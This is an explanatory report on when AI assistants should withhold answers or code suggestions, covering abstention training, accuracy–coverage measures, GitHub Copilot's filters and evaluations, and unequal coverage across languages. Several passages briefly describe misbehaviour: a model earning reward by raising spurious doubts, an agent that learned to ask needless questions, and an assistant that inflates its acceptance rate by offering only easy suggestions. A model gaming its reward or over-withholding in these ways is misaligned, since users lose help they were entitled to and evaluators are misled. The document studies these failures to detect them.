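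In these studies, training a separate model for each penalty gives the clearest control over caution, but every new penalty requires another training run. Each run for the small medical model took between 21 and 33 GPU-hours. The model trained for a given penalty also doesn't always score best under it. On the mathematics problems, the model trained for a penalty of 1 slightly outscored the one trained for 2 when a mistake lost 2 points.

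A builder can also use the models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing each question a model declines to the next one. A sequence of the four models trained on penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 solved 88.5% of the mathematics problems and got 6.9% wrong, using an average of 1.53 queries per problem. The penalty-1 model alone solved 87.6% and got 6.3% wrong with one query, so the sequence added little on these problems.

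For most builders, it is sensible to start with a confidence threshold outside the model, because it needs little training and is easy to change. Training the model to abstain becomes worthwhile when its confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right, and the builder has a reliable way to check answers and plenty of questions like those users will ask. One fixed penalty for wrong answers is enough if mistakes are about equally serious everywhere. If they aren't, two or three models may be manageable, for example one for casual questions and one for medical ones. A single adjustable model would be more convenient, but the builder should confirm that its behaviour changes at each setting.

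### What a useful admission contains

Three rewards give every abstention the same score, so training doesn't favor a reply that explains the difficulty over a less helpful, bare "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues examined 44 abstentions from their puzzle models. In 59%, the stated reason was time or effort, as in "This is taking too long", while in only 14% had the reasoning reached a logical impasse. The wording was similar whether the model had avoided an error or given up on a problem that a less cautious model often solved, so users can't rely on the stated reason as a diagnosis.

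A model's partial work can be useful even when it doesn't reach an answer. In one puzzle about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, a cautious model showed that a character named Harper must be a liar, then stopped without solving the rest. Including that result in the reply would have left the user with less to work out. As with claims in a long answer, the model should include only the steps it is confident in.

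If a question lacks information needed to answer it, the reply should state what is missing. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a school mathematics problem in which Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah. Adrien's salary then rose by 40%, and the task is to find their new combined salary, but Lylah's rise isn't clearly stated. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, considered abstaining and then answered 99,076.92. This counts as wrong on the test, although it is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%. A better reply would give the figure, state that assumption and ask whether it holds.

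Training can directly reward a model for saying it does not know. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a method, Abstain-R1, that rewards a model for declining questions that the given information cannot settle and for correctly identifying what is missing. The more helpful an abstention is, the more confident the model should be before it answers instead. If a right answer is worth 1 point to the user and a wrong one −1, the confidence threshold for answering is 50% when an abstention is worth 0, and 65% when it includes a good explanation worth 0.3. The builder has to check that the information really is missing, or the model could earn the 0.3 by raising spurious doubts about questions it could answer, much as Cursor's agent learned to ask needless questions.

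Retrying a question that a model has declined to answer is sometimes worthwhile. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave their penalty-1 model each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping once it answered, the share solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but the share answered wrongly also rose, from 3% to 7%. About one in five of the extra answers was wrong, so an assistant that retries automatically should tell the user that it declined at first.

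An agent that edits files has more to report, because it may have changed things before it got stuck. Arora and colleagues suggest that it could undo its changes, tell the user it is stuck or pass the task to another model, though they did not test coding agents. Whichever it does, the user needs to know which changes remain, what the agent tried and where it stopped.

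## Measuring whether a system withholds well

To judge how well an assistant withholds suggestions, an evaluator needs to know how often it makes them, how often they are right, and what users lose when it makes none. The first two are easy to measure on test questions with known answers, but the third is much harder because logs of real use don't record it.

### Selective accuracy at each level of coverage

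An accuracy–coverage curve shows how selective accuracy changes as the threshold moves. The evaluator ranks a system's outputs by confidence and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, up to 100%. If confidence is informative, accuracy is high at low coverage and falls towards the system's overall accuracy as coverage rises. If confidence is useless, the curve is roughly flat.

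The curves of two systems can cross. Suppose assistants A and B each have 100 chances to make a suggestion, and the evaluator tries three cut-offs for each. At a threshold of *t*, a correct suggestion scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one scores −*t*, so the total is the number of correct suggestions minus *t* times the number shown.

| Assistant | Shown | Right | Selective accuracy | Score if *t* is 50% | Score if *t* is 80% |
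|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 | −20 |
| A | 60 | 50 | 83% | 20 | 2 |
| A | 30 | 30 | 100% | 15 | 6 |
| B | 100 | 74 | 74% | 24 | −6 |
| B | 60 | 48 | 80% | 18 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 26 | 87% | 11 | 2 |

If the costs imply a threshold *t* of 50%, the best choice is B, which shows every suggestion. If they imply 80%, it is A, which shows only 30. Terven and colleagues write the average score as coverage × (selective accuracy − *t*), so a system scores better than one that never makes suggestions only if its selective accuracy is above *t*. The evaluator should choose the cut-off on separate data, because picking the best row after seeing the answers makes a system look better than it is.

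Researchers often reduce the curve, or the confidence scores behind it, to a single number. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) works out which costs are implicit in common measures. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%, while plain accuracy uses only a threshold of 50%. The paper proves that no set of weights would make expected calibration error or the area under the retention curve (a close relative of the accuracy–coverage curve) rank systems by their value for yes-or-no decisions. It recommends averaging over the costs that are plausible for the task. For example, a builder who expects thresholds between 15% and 30% can average the score over only that range.

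The area under the curve of selective risk can also be too sensitive to one very confident mistake, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out. In the example of ten suggestions, the most confident mistake ranks fourth. Moving it to first place nearly doubles the average selective risk, from 0.19 to 0.37, although the move changes nothing at any cut-off that shows at least four suggestions. The paper's replacement counts mistakes as a share of all occasions, including those where the system stayed silent, and rises only from 0.12 to 0.15.

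A model that has learned to abstain usually has just one level of coverage, so it has no curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a model with a confidence filter by adjusting the filter until both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their error rates. This is a fair test of which one selects answers better at that coverage, but it doesn't show whether that coverage suits the user. If the trained model answers 40% of questions and answering 70% would be better given the costs, the filter may be the better choice even if its error rate is higher at 40%.

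### Why acceptance rate misleads

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by offering only easy suggestions. Suppose a programmer pauses 1,000 times. At 100 pauses the assistant can offer a closing bracket, and at the other 900 a line of code. A bracket takes 0.1 seconds to check and saves 0.3 seconds if accepted, while a line takes 3 seconds to check and saves 15.

| | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Net time saved |
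|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and lines | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 1,367 seconds |
| Brackets only | 100 | 90 | 90% | 17 seconds |

Withholding every line of code multiplies the acceptance rate by 2.5 but removes almost all of the benefit. GitHub found a narrower form of this problem, a bias towards short suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

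Reporting the number of accepted suggestions alongside the acceptance rate shows the problem in this example, because the number falls from 360 to 90. But this count treats a bracket the same as a line, so a builder also needs to measure how much each accepted suggestion helped.

### Checking the CDHF figures

The share of hidden suggestions that people had rejected can make a filter look better than it is. CDHF, Mozannar and colleagues' Copilot filter, hid 52.9% of suggestions, and people had rejected 91.3% of those. But hiding suggestions at random would have given a share of 77.5%. The next table shows the calculation for 1,000 suggestions.

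| | No filter | Hide 529 at random | Hide 529 with CDHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, would have been rejected | 0 | 410 | 483 |
| Hidden, would have been accepted | 0 | 119 | 46 |
| Shown and accepted | 225 | 106 | 179 |
| Shown and rejected | 775 | 365 | 292 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 22.5% | 38.0% |

CDHF is much better than chance, but it withholds 46 of the 225 suggestions that programmers accepted, about a fifth. The 91.3% figure makes this easy to overlook.

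The paper gives an acceptance rate of 45.6% instead of 38%. It calculates the new rate as

22.5 × (1 − 0.529 × 0.087) / 0.471 = 45.6

The product 0.529 × 0.087 is 4.6%, which is the share of *all* suggestions that CDHF would hide and programmers had accepted. The formula instead removes 4.6% of the *accepted* suggestions. For every 1,000 suggestions it therefore subtracts about 10 from the 225 accepted, when it should subtract 46. The correct calculation is

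(22.5 − 100 × 0.529 × 0.087) / 0.471 = 38.0

The gain is then 15.5 percentage points, not 23.1. The same error seems to affect the paper's more cautious setting, which hides 25.3% of suggestions. For that setting, the introduction reports a gain of 7.2 points, which matches the faulty formula. The corrected formula gives 5.8.

Whether the filter is worth using depends not only on the corrected rate but also on how long a suggestion takes to check and how much time accepting it saves. Dividing the first time by the second gives the threshold, the acceptance rate at which showing suggestions breaks even. Programmers had accepted 8.7% of the suggestions that CDHF would hide, so hiding them saves time on average if the threshold is above 8.7%. If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting it saves 15, the threshold is 20%, and CDHF raises the net saving from 375 seconds to about 1,270.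 If accepting a suggestion saved 60 seconds, the threshold would be 5%, and the filter would lose time on average.

### What users would have done with withheld suggestions

The CDHF calculation was possible only because Copilot had shown every suggestion in the log. Once a filter is running, users can't react to the suggestions it hides, so a filter that wrongly hides everything for a new programming language can look successful. Evaluators can recover the missing evidence in three main ways.

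The most direct way to measure whether an assistant withholds well is to show users a small random sample of the suggestions it would have withheld. Suppose it would withhold 5,000 suggestions a day but shows 100 of them at random, and users accept eight. They would probably have accepted about 8% of the rest, or roughly 400 a day. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, but if the threshold for showing a suggestion is 20%, even the top of that range supports withholding on average. If checking a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting one saves 15, users together lose a net three minutes a day to the sample.

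Even with an average of 8%, some group of suggestions could still be worth showing. The builder can look for such a group by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, for example showing one in ten suggestions there and one in 100 elsewhere. To estimate the total, the builder then counts each acceptance just below the threshold as ten and each acceptance elsewhere as 100.

Sampling withheld suggestions means deliberately showing people some that the assistant expects to be unhelpful. That is tolerable for a line of code but not for a doubtful answer about a drug dose. For a chatbot, having experts grade the withheld answers in private is safer. So is using questions with known answers and making the model give its best guess after each "I don't know", as Zong and colleagues did. A sample also records only whether people accepted a suggestion, and people who rarely see suggestions may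 react differently from those who see them all the time.

A builder can instead replay recorded sessions. The new system receives the code or text as it stood at some moment, and the evaluator compares its output with what the person did next. Replay takes few resources and doesn't disturb users, so it suits a builder with many versions to compare. But the recording contains a reaction only to the suggestion the old system showed. If the new one offers something different, a judge, usually a language model, has to guess whether the person would have wanted it. Comparing the suggestion with what the person typed is stricter but penalises good code that is written differently. Like the CDHF test, replay can't show how a different suggestion would have changed the rest of the session.

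Randomised trials avoid this guessing by assigning users at random to two versions and comparing the results over a week or two. If one version hides useful suggestions, its users should get less help, even if nobody knows which hidden suggestions would have helped. The results can be imprecise, however. In the final trial of GitHub's unified Copilot model, accepted suggestions per user rose by 4.4%, plus or minus 7.4 points, so the true change could have been anything from a 3% fall to a 12% rise. Random assignment also doesn't correct for a poor outcome measure. If a trial measures only the acceptance rate, it can show that a change raised that rate, but not that it helped anyone.

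### GitHub's offline measures

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes one of the most complete published methods for measuring when a code assistant should withhold a suggestion. The method combines written test cases, recorded situations and live trials.

Some test cases, called MustAvoid, check whether the model avoids a suggestion that people judged undesirable. A model that never suggested anything would presumably pass them all, so the engineers also use cases where a suggestion is necessary or welcome.

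One measure for recorded situations is the new model's rate of silence where programmers rejected an earlier suggestion, divided by its rate where they accepted one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model stays silent equally often whether or not programmers wanted a suggestion. The next table shows three stages in training the model for nearby and distant edits, using the newer version of the test cases.

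| Stage | MustAvoid cases passed | Points on cases needing or welcoming a suggestion, out of 79 | Silence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 86.7% | 36.8 | 1.59 |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 45.4 | 2.11 |
| Second round | 89.1% | 45.6 | 2.23 |

The measures agree that reinforcement learning helped, but disagree about the second round, which improved the ratio while the model passed fewer MustAvoid cases.

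The ratio is easier to interpret when combined with an acceptance rate. If programmers had accepted 22.5% of the earlier suggestions, as in the CDHF data, a ratio of 1.59 would mean they had accepted about 15% of those the new model dropped, and a ratio of 2.23 would mean about 11.5%. A builder can compare these percentages directly with a threshold.

Like selective accuracy, the ratio depends on how much the system withholds. In its cautious setting, CDHF hid 31% of rejected suggestions and 6% of accepted ones, a ratio of 5.2. When it hid 52.9% of all suggestions, the ratio fell to 3.0. A system can therefore improve its ratio just by withholding only in the clearest cases, so an evaluator should report the rates for rejected and accepted suggestions, not only their ratio.

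GitHub's engineers also checked whether their offline measures predicted live results, using 20 versions of the model that had completed a trial. None of the correlations was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Versions with a better ratio of acceptances to rejections, as judged by a language model on recorded situations, tended to have fewer dismissals in live use, with a rank correlation of −0.71 in the first phase of development and −0.45 in the second. But versions that scored higher on the cases calling for a suggestion tended to have more dismissals (0.84 and 0.60), perhaps because those cases reward suggesting more often. How often a version stayed silent had no consistent relationship with how much code people kept.

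### When live measures disagree

GitHub tracks 12 measures in live trials. One is the number of accepted characters still in place 30 seconds or five minutes later. This captures more of a suggestion's value than a count of acceptances, because it excludes code that the programmer accepts and promptly deletes. However, longer suggestions can raise the number even if programmers keep the same share of each one. The engineers cap each user's total at 35,000 characters so that a few people can't dominate the average. They also count suggestions that users actively dismiss separately from those that users ignore.

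The next table compares the final unified model with the pair of models it replaced. The first trial changed only the model, and the second also changed how the editor requested and displayed suggestions.

| Measure, per user | New model only | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +7.7% ± 6.9 | +4.8% ± 6.2 |
| Accepted | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
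| Ignored | +9.3% ± 6.9 | +5.6% ± 6.1 |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
| Characters kept after 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |

An evaluator who looked only at speed and the number of acceptances would have approved the new model on its own, but the retained characters and dismissals show that it was worse for users in other ways. The acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by shown suggestions) was about 4% lower than before in the first trial and almost unchanged in the second, so it barely reflects the rise in dismissals in one trial and the fall in the other.

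The engineers also tested a feature that reveals a suggestion gradually as the model writes it. Without the feature, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions, but the number of characters they kept after 30 seconds hardly changed (−1.3% ± 5.5). The feature seems to have increased acceptances without measurably increasing the amount of useful code.

With so many measures, some will appear to change by chance. If 12 independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. After a correction for this, the fall in dismissals in the second trial was no longer significant, but the gain in speed remained significant. GitHub's engineers also warn that choosing the best of 24 candidates by their trial results tends to exaggerate the winner's gains. They add that finding no significant difference doesn't prove two versions are equally good. The final system could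 still have reduced the code that people kept after 30 seconds by almost 9%.

People can also notice faults at once that measurements miss. In an early round, two versions passed the offline tests and the live trial, but staff who used them found that they interrupted too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. In response, the engineers wrote 19 test cases for important behaviour and known failures. Only 25 users of the final model replied to a later survey. Of these, 22 reported no difference in quality and three reported an improvement, but two people said that suggestions were missing for edits that seemed obvious. Such complaints are weak evidence of how often a problem occurs, but they can help a builder find withheld suggestions that would not appear in any log.

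### Acceptance without attention

Acceptance is a useful signal only if people check what they accept. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do, with 55 students in an introductory programming course at Temple University. The students had an hour to solve a standard problem in Java with a tool that suggested one line at a time. The researchers secretly mixed in some misleading suggestions as attention checks, such as code that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students who accepted one failed the check.

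Students who accepted suggestions with the Tab key more often tended to fail more attention checks (rank correlation 0.73). Spending longer on each suggestion before acting was weakly associated with failing fewer (−0.26). Neither frequent acceptance (−0.10) nor failing attention checks (−0.17) correlated strongly with how many tests the finished program passed.

The correlation is strong partly because the overall acceptance rate includes the misleading suggestions, and a student who accepts everything will fail every check. Suppose one student accepts 80% of all suggestions and another 20%, and neither reads any of them. The first will fail about 80% of the checks and the second about 20%, although they are equally inattentive. A better test would compare how often each student accepts ordinary suggestions with how often they accept misleading ones. A student who accepts 80% of ordinary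 suggestions and 10% of misleading ones is reading carefully, despite a high acceptance rate.

The number of acceptances in the study also depends on how acceptance is defined. On average, students used Tab to accept 17.1 suggestions that they left unedited and another 17.7 that they edited immediately. Hutchison and colleagues counted the edited ones as rejections. Counting every press of Tab would have given about twice as many acceptances.

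The participants were beginners from one course working on one problem, so experienced programmers may behave differently. Still, a builder who sees a very high acceptance rate has reason to find out whether the suggestions are good or users have stopped checking them. Planting errors in real work would be irresponsible, but the builder can look at how users responded to suggestions that later turned out to contain bugs.

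### Users who get worse service

A system that withholds well on average can still do it badly for some of its users. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers for photographs, X-rays and text. Raising the confidence a classifier needed before it answered improved average accuracy on all five datasets. But it helped the group with the lowest accuracy less than the others, and on one dataset it lowered that group's accuracy.

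This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It can be confidently wrong about patients who have the fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis. Suppose it diagnoses 60 of 100 such patients correctly, but 30 of its 40 mistakes are among its 50 most confident answers. Withholding its 50 less confident answers would lower its accuracy for these patients from 60% to 40%.

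On a set of sentence pairs, withholding half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any withholding, raising the threshold for answering improved accuracy for all of them. Their method requires a group label for each training example, which is not always available.

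Even when a system's answers are accurate for everyone, some people may get fewer of them. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial models that classify text. The system handled a request automatically if the model's confidence was at least 90%, and otherwise passed it to a person. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna correctly classified "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98%, 52% and 30%, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer.

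GPT-6 Luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the models were less accurate in most other languages. But even when a model understood a request correctly in both English and another language, it handled the English version more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model. The usual checks would not have revealed this gap, because the error rate among handled requests was at most 8.2% in any language, and GPT-6 Luna's calibration error in other languages was within 1.8 points of its error in English.

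Setting a separate threshold for each language did not solve the problem. When Yao and colleagues chose thresholds to give an error rate of 5% in every language, the share of requests the models handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for other languages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains why this can happen. If every group has the same limit on errors, a group for which the model makes more errors gets fewer answers. Translating requests into English first reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points at the 90% threshold, but at the 5% error rate the models still handled a larger share of the requests originally in English.

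Equal coverage across groups is not a sufficient goal either. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, point out that adding random noise to confidence scores evens out coverage, because it makes the choice of what to withhold more arbitrary. In one of their tests, a score that gave more even coverage also produced more errors overall. They recommend checking coverage and error rate together and comparing any improvement with what noise alone would achieve.

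A comparison between groups also depends on which questions it includes. Grimbly found that models' confidence ranked answers better in English than in African languages. This gap almost disappeared when the English questions were restricted to the hardest ones, because confidence was a poor guide there too. Most of the gap remained when the comparison instead used questions of equal difficulty in English. The models still got fewer of these questions right in the African languages, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from worse confidence estimates and how much from the questions being harder for the models. The effect on the person asking is the same, but the remedy may differ. Better confidence estimates would address the first cause, while the second requires a model that knows the language better.

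### Signs of failure and how to check them

| Sign | Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The acceptance rate rises, but people accept fewer suggestions or keep less text. | The system offers only easy or short suggestions. | Compare the time saved or text kept per user. |
| People rejected most of the hidden suggestions, but they reject most suggestions anyway. | The filter may be little better than chance. | Compare it with random hiding, and count the accepted suggestions it would lose. |
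| The score is below zero at the threshold the costs imply. | The system does more harm than constant silence. | Raise the cut-off and test it on new data. |
| The log contains almost no suggestions for some kind of work. | The system may be withholding useful help there. | Show a small random sample, or have experts grade the withheld outputs. |
| Offline scores improve, but dismissals rise. | The test may reward suggesting too often. | Add cases where silence is best, and run a randomised trial. |
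| People accept nearly everything, very quickly. | They may have stopped checking. | Compare how often they accept good suggestions and faulty ones. |
| Average accuracy rises with the threshold, but one group's accuracy falls. | The model is confidently wrong about that group. | Plot a separate accuracy–coverage curve for each group. |
| Error rates are similar across groups, but some groups get fewer answers. | The system withholds more right answers from them. | Report each group's coverage and the share of its right answers that the system withheld. |
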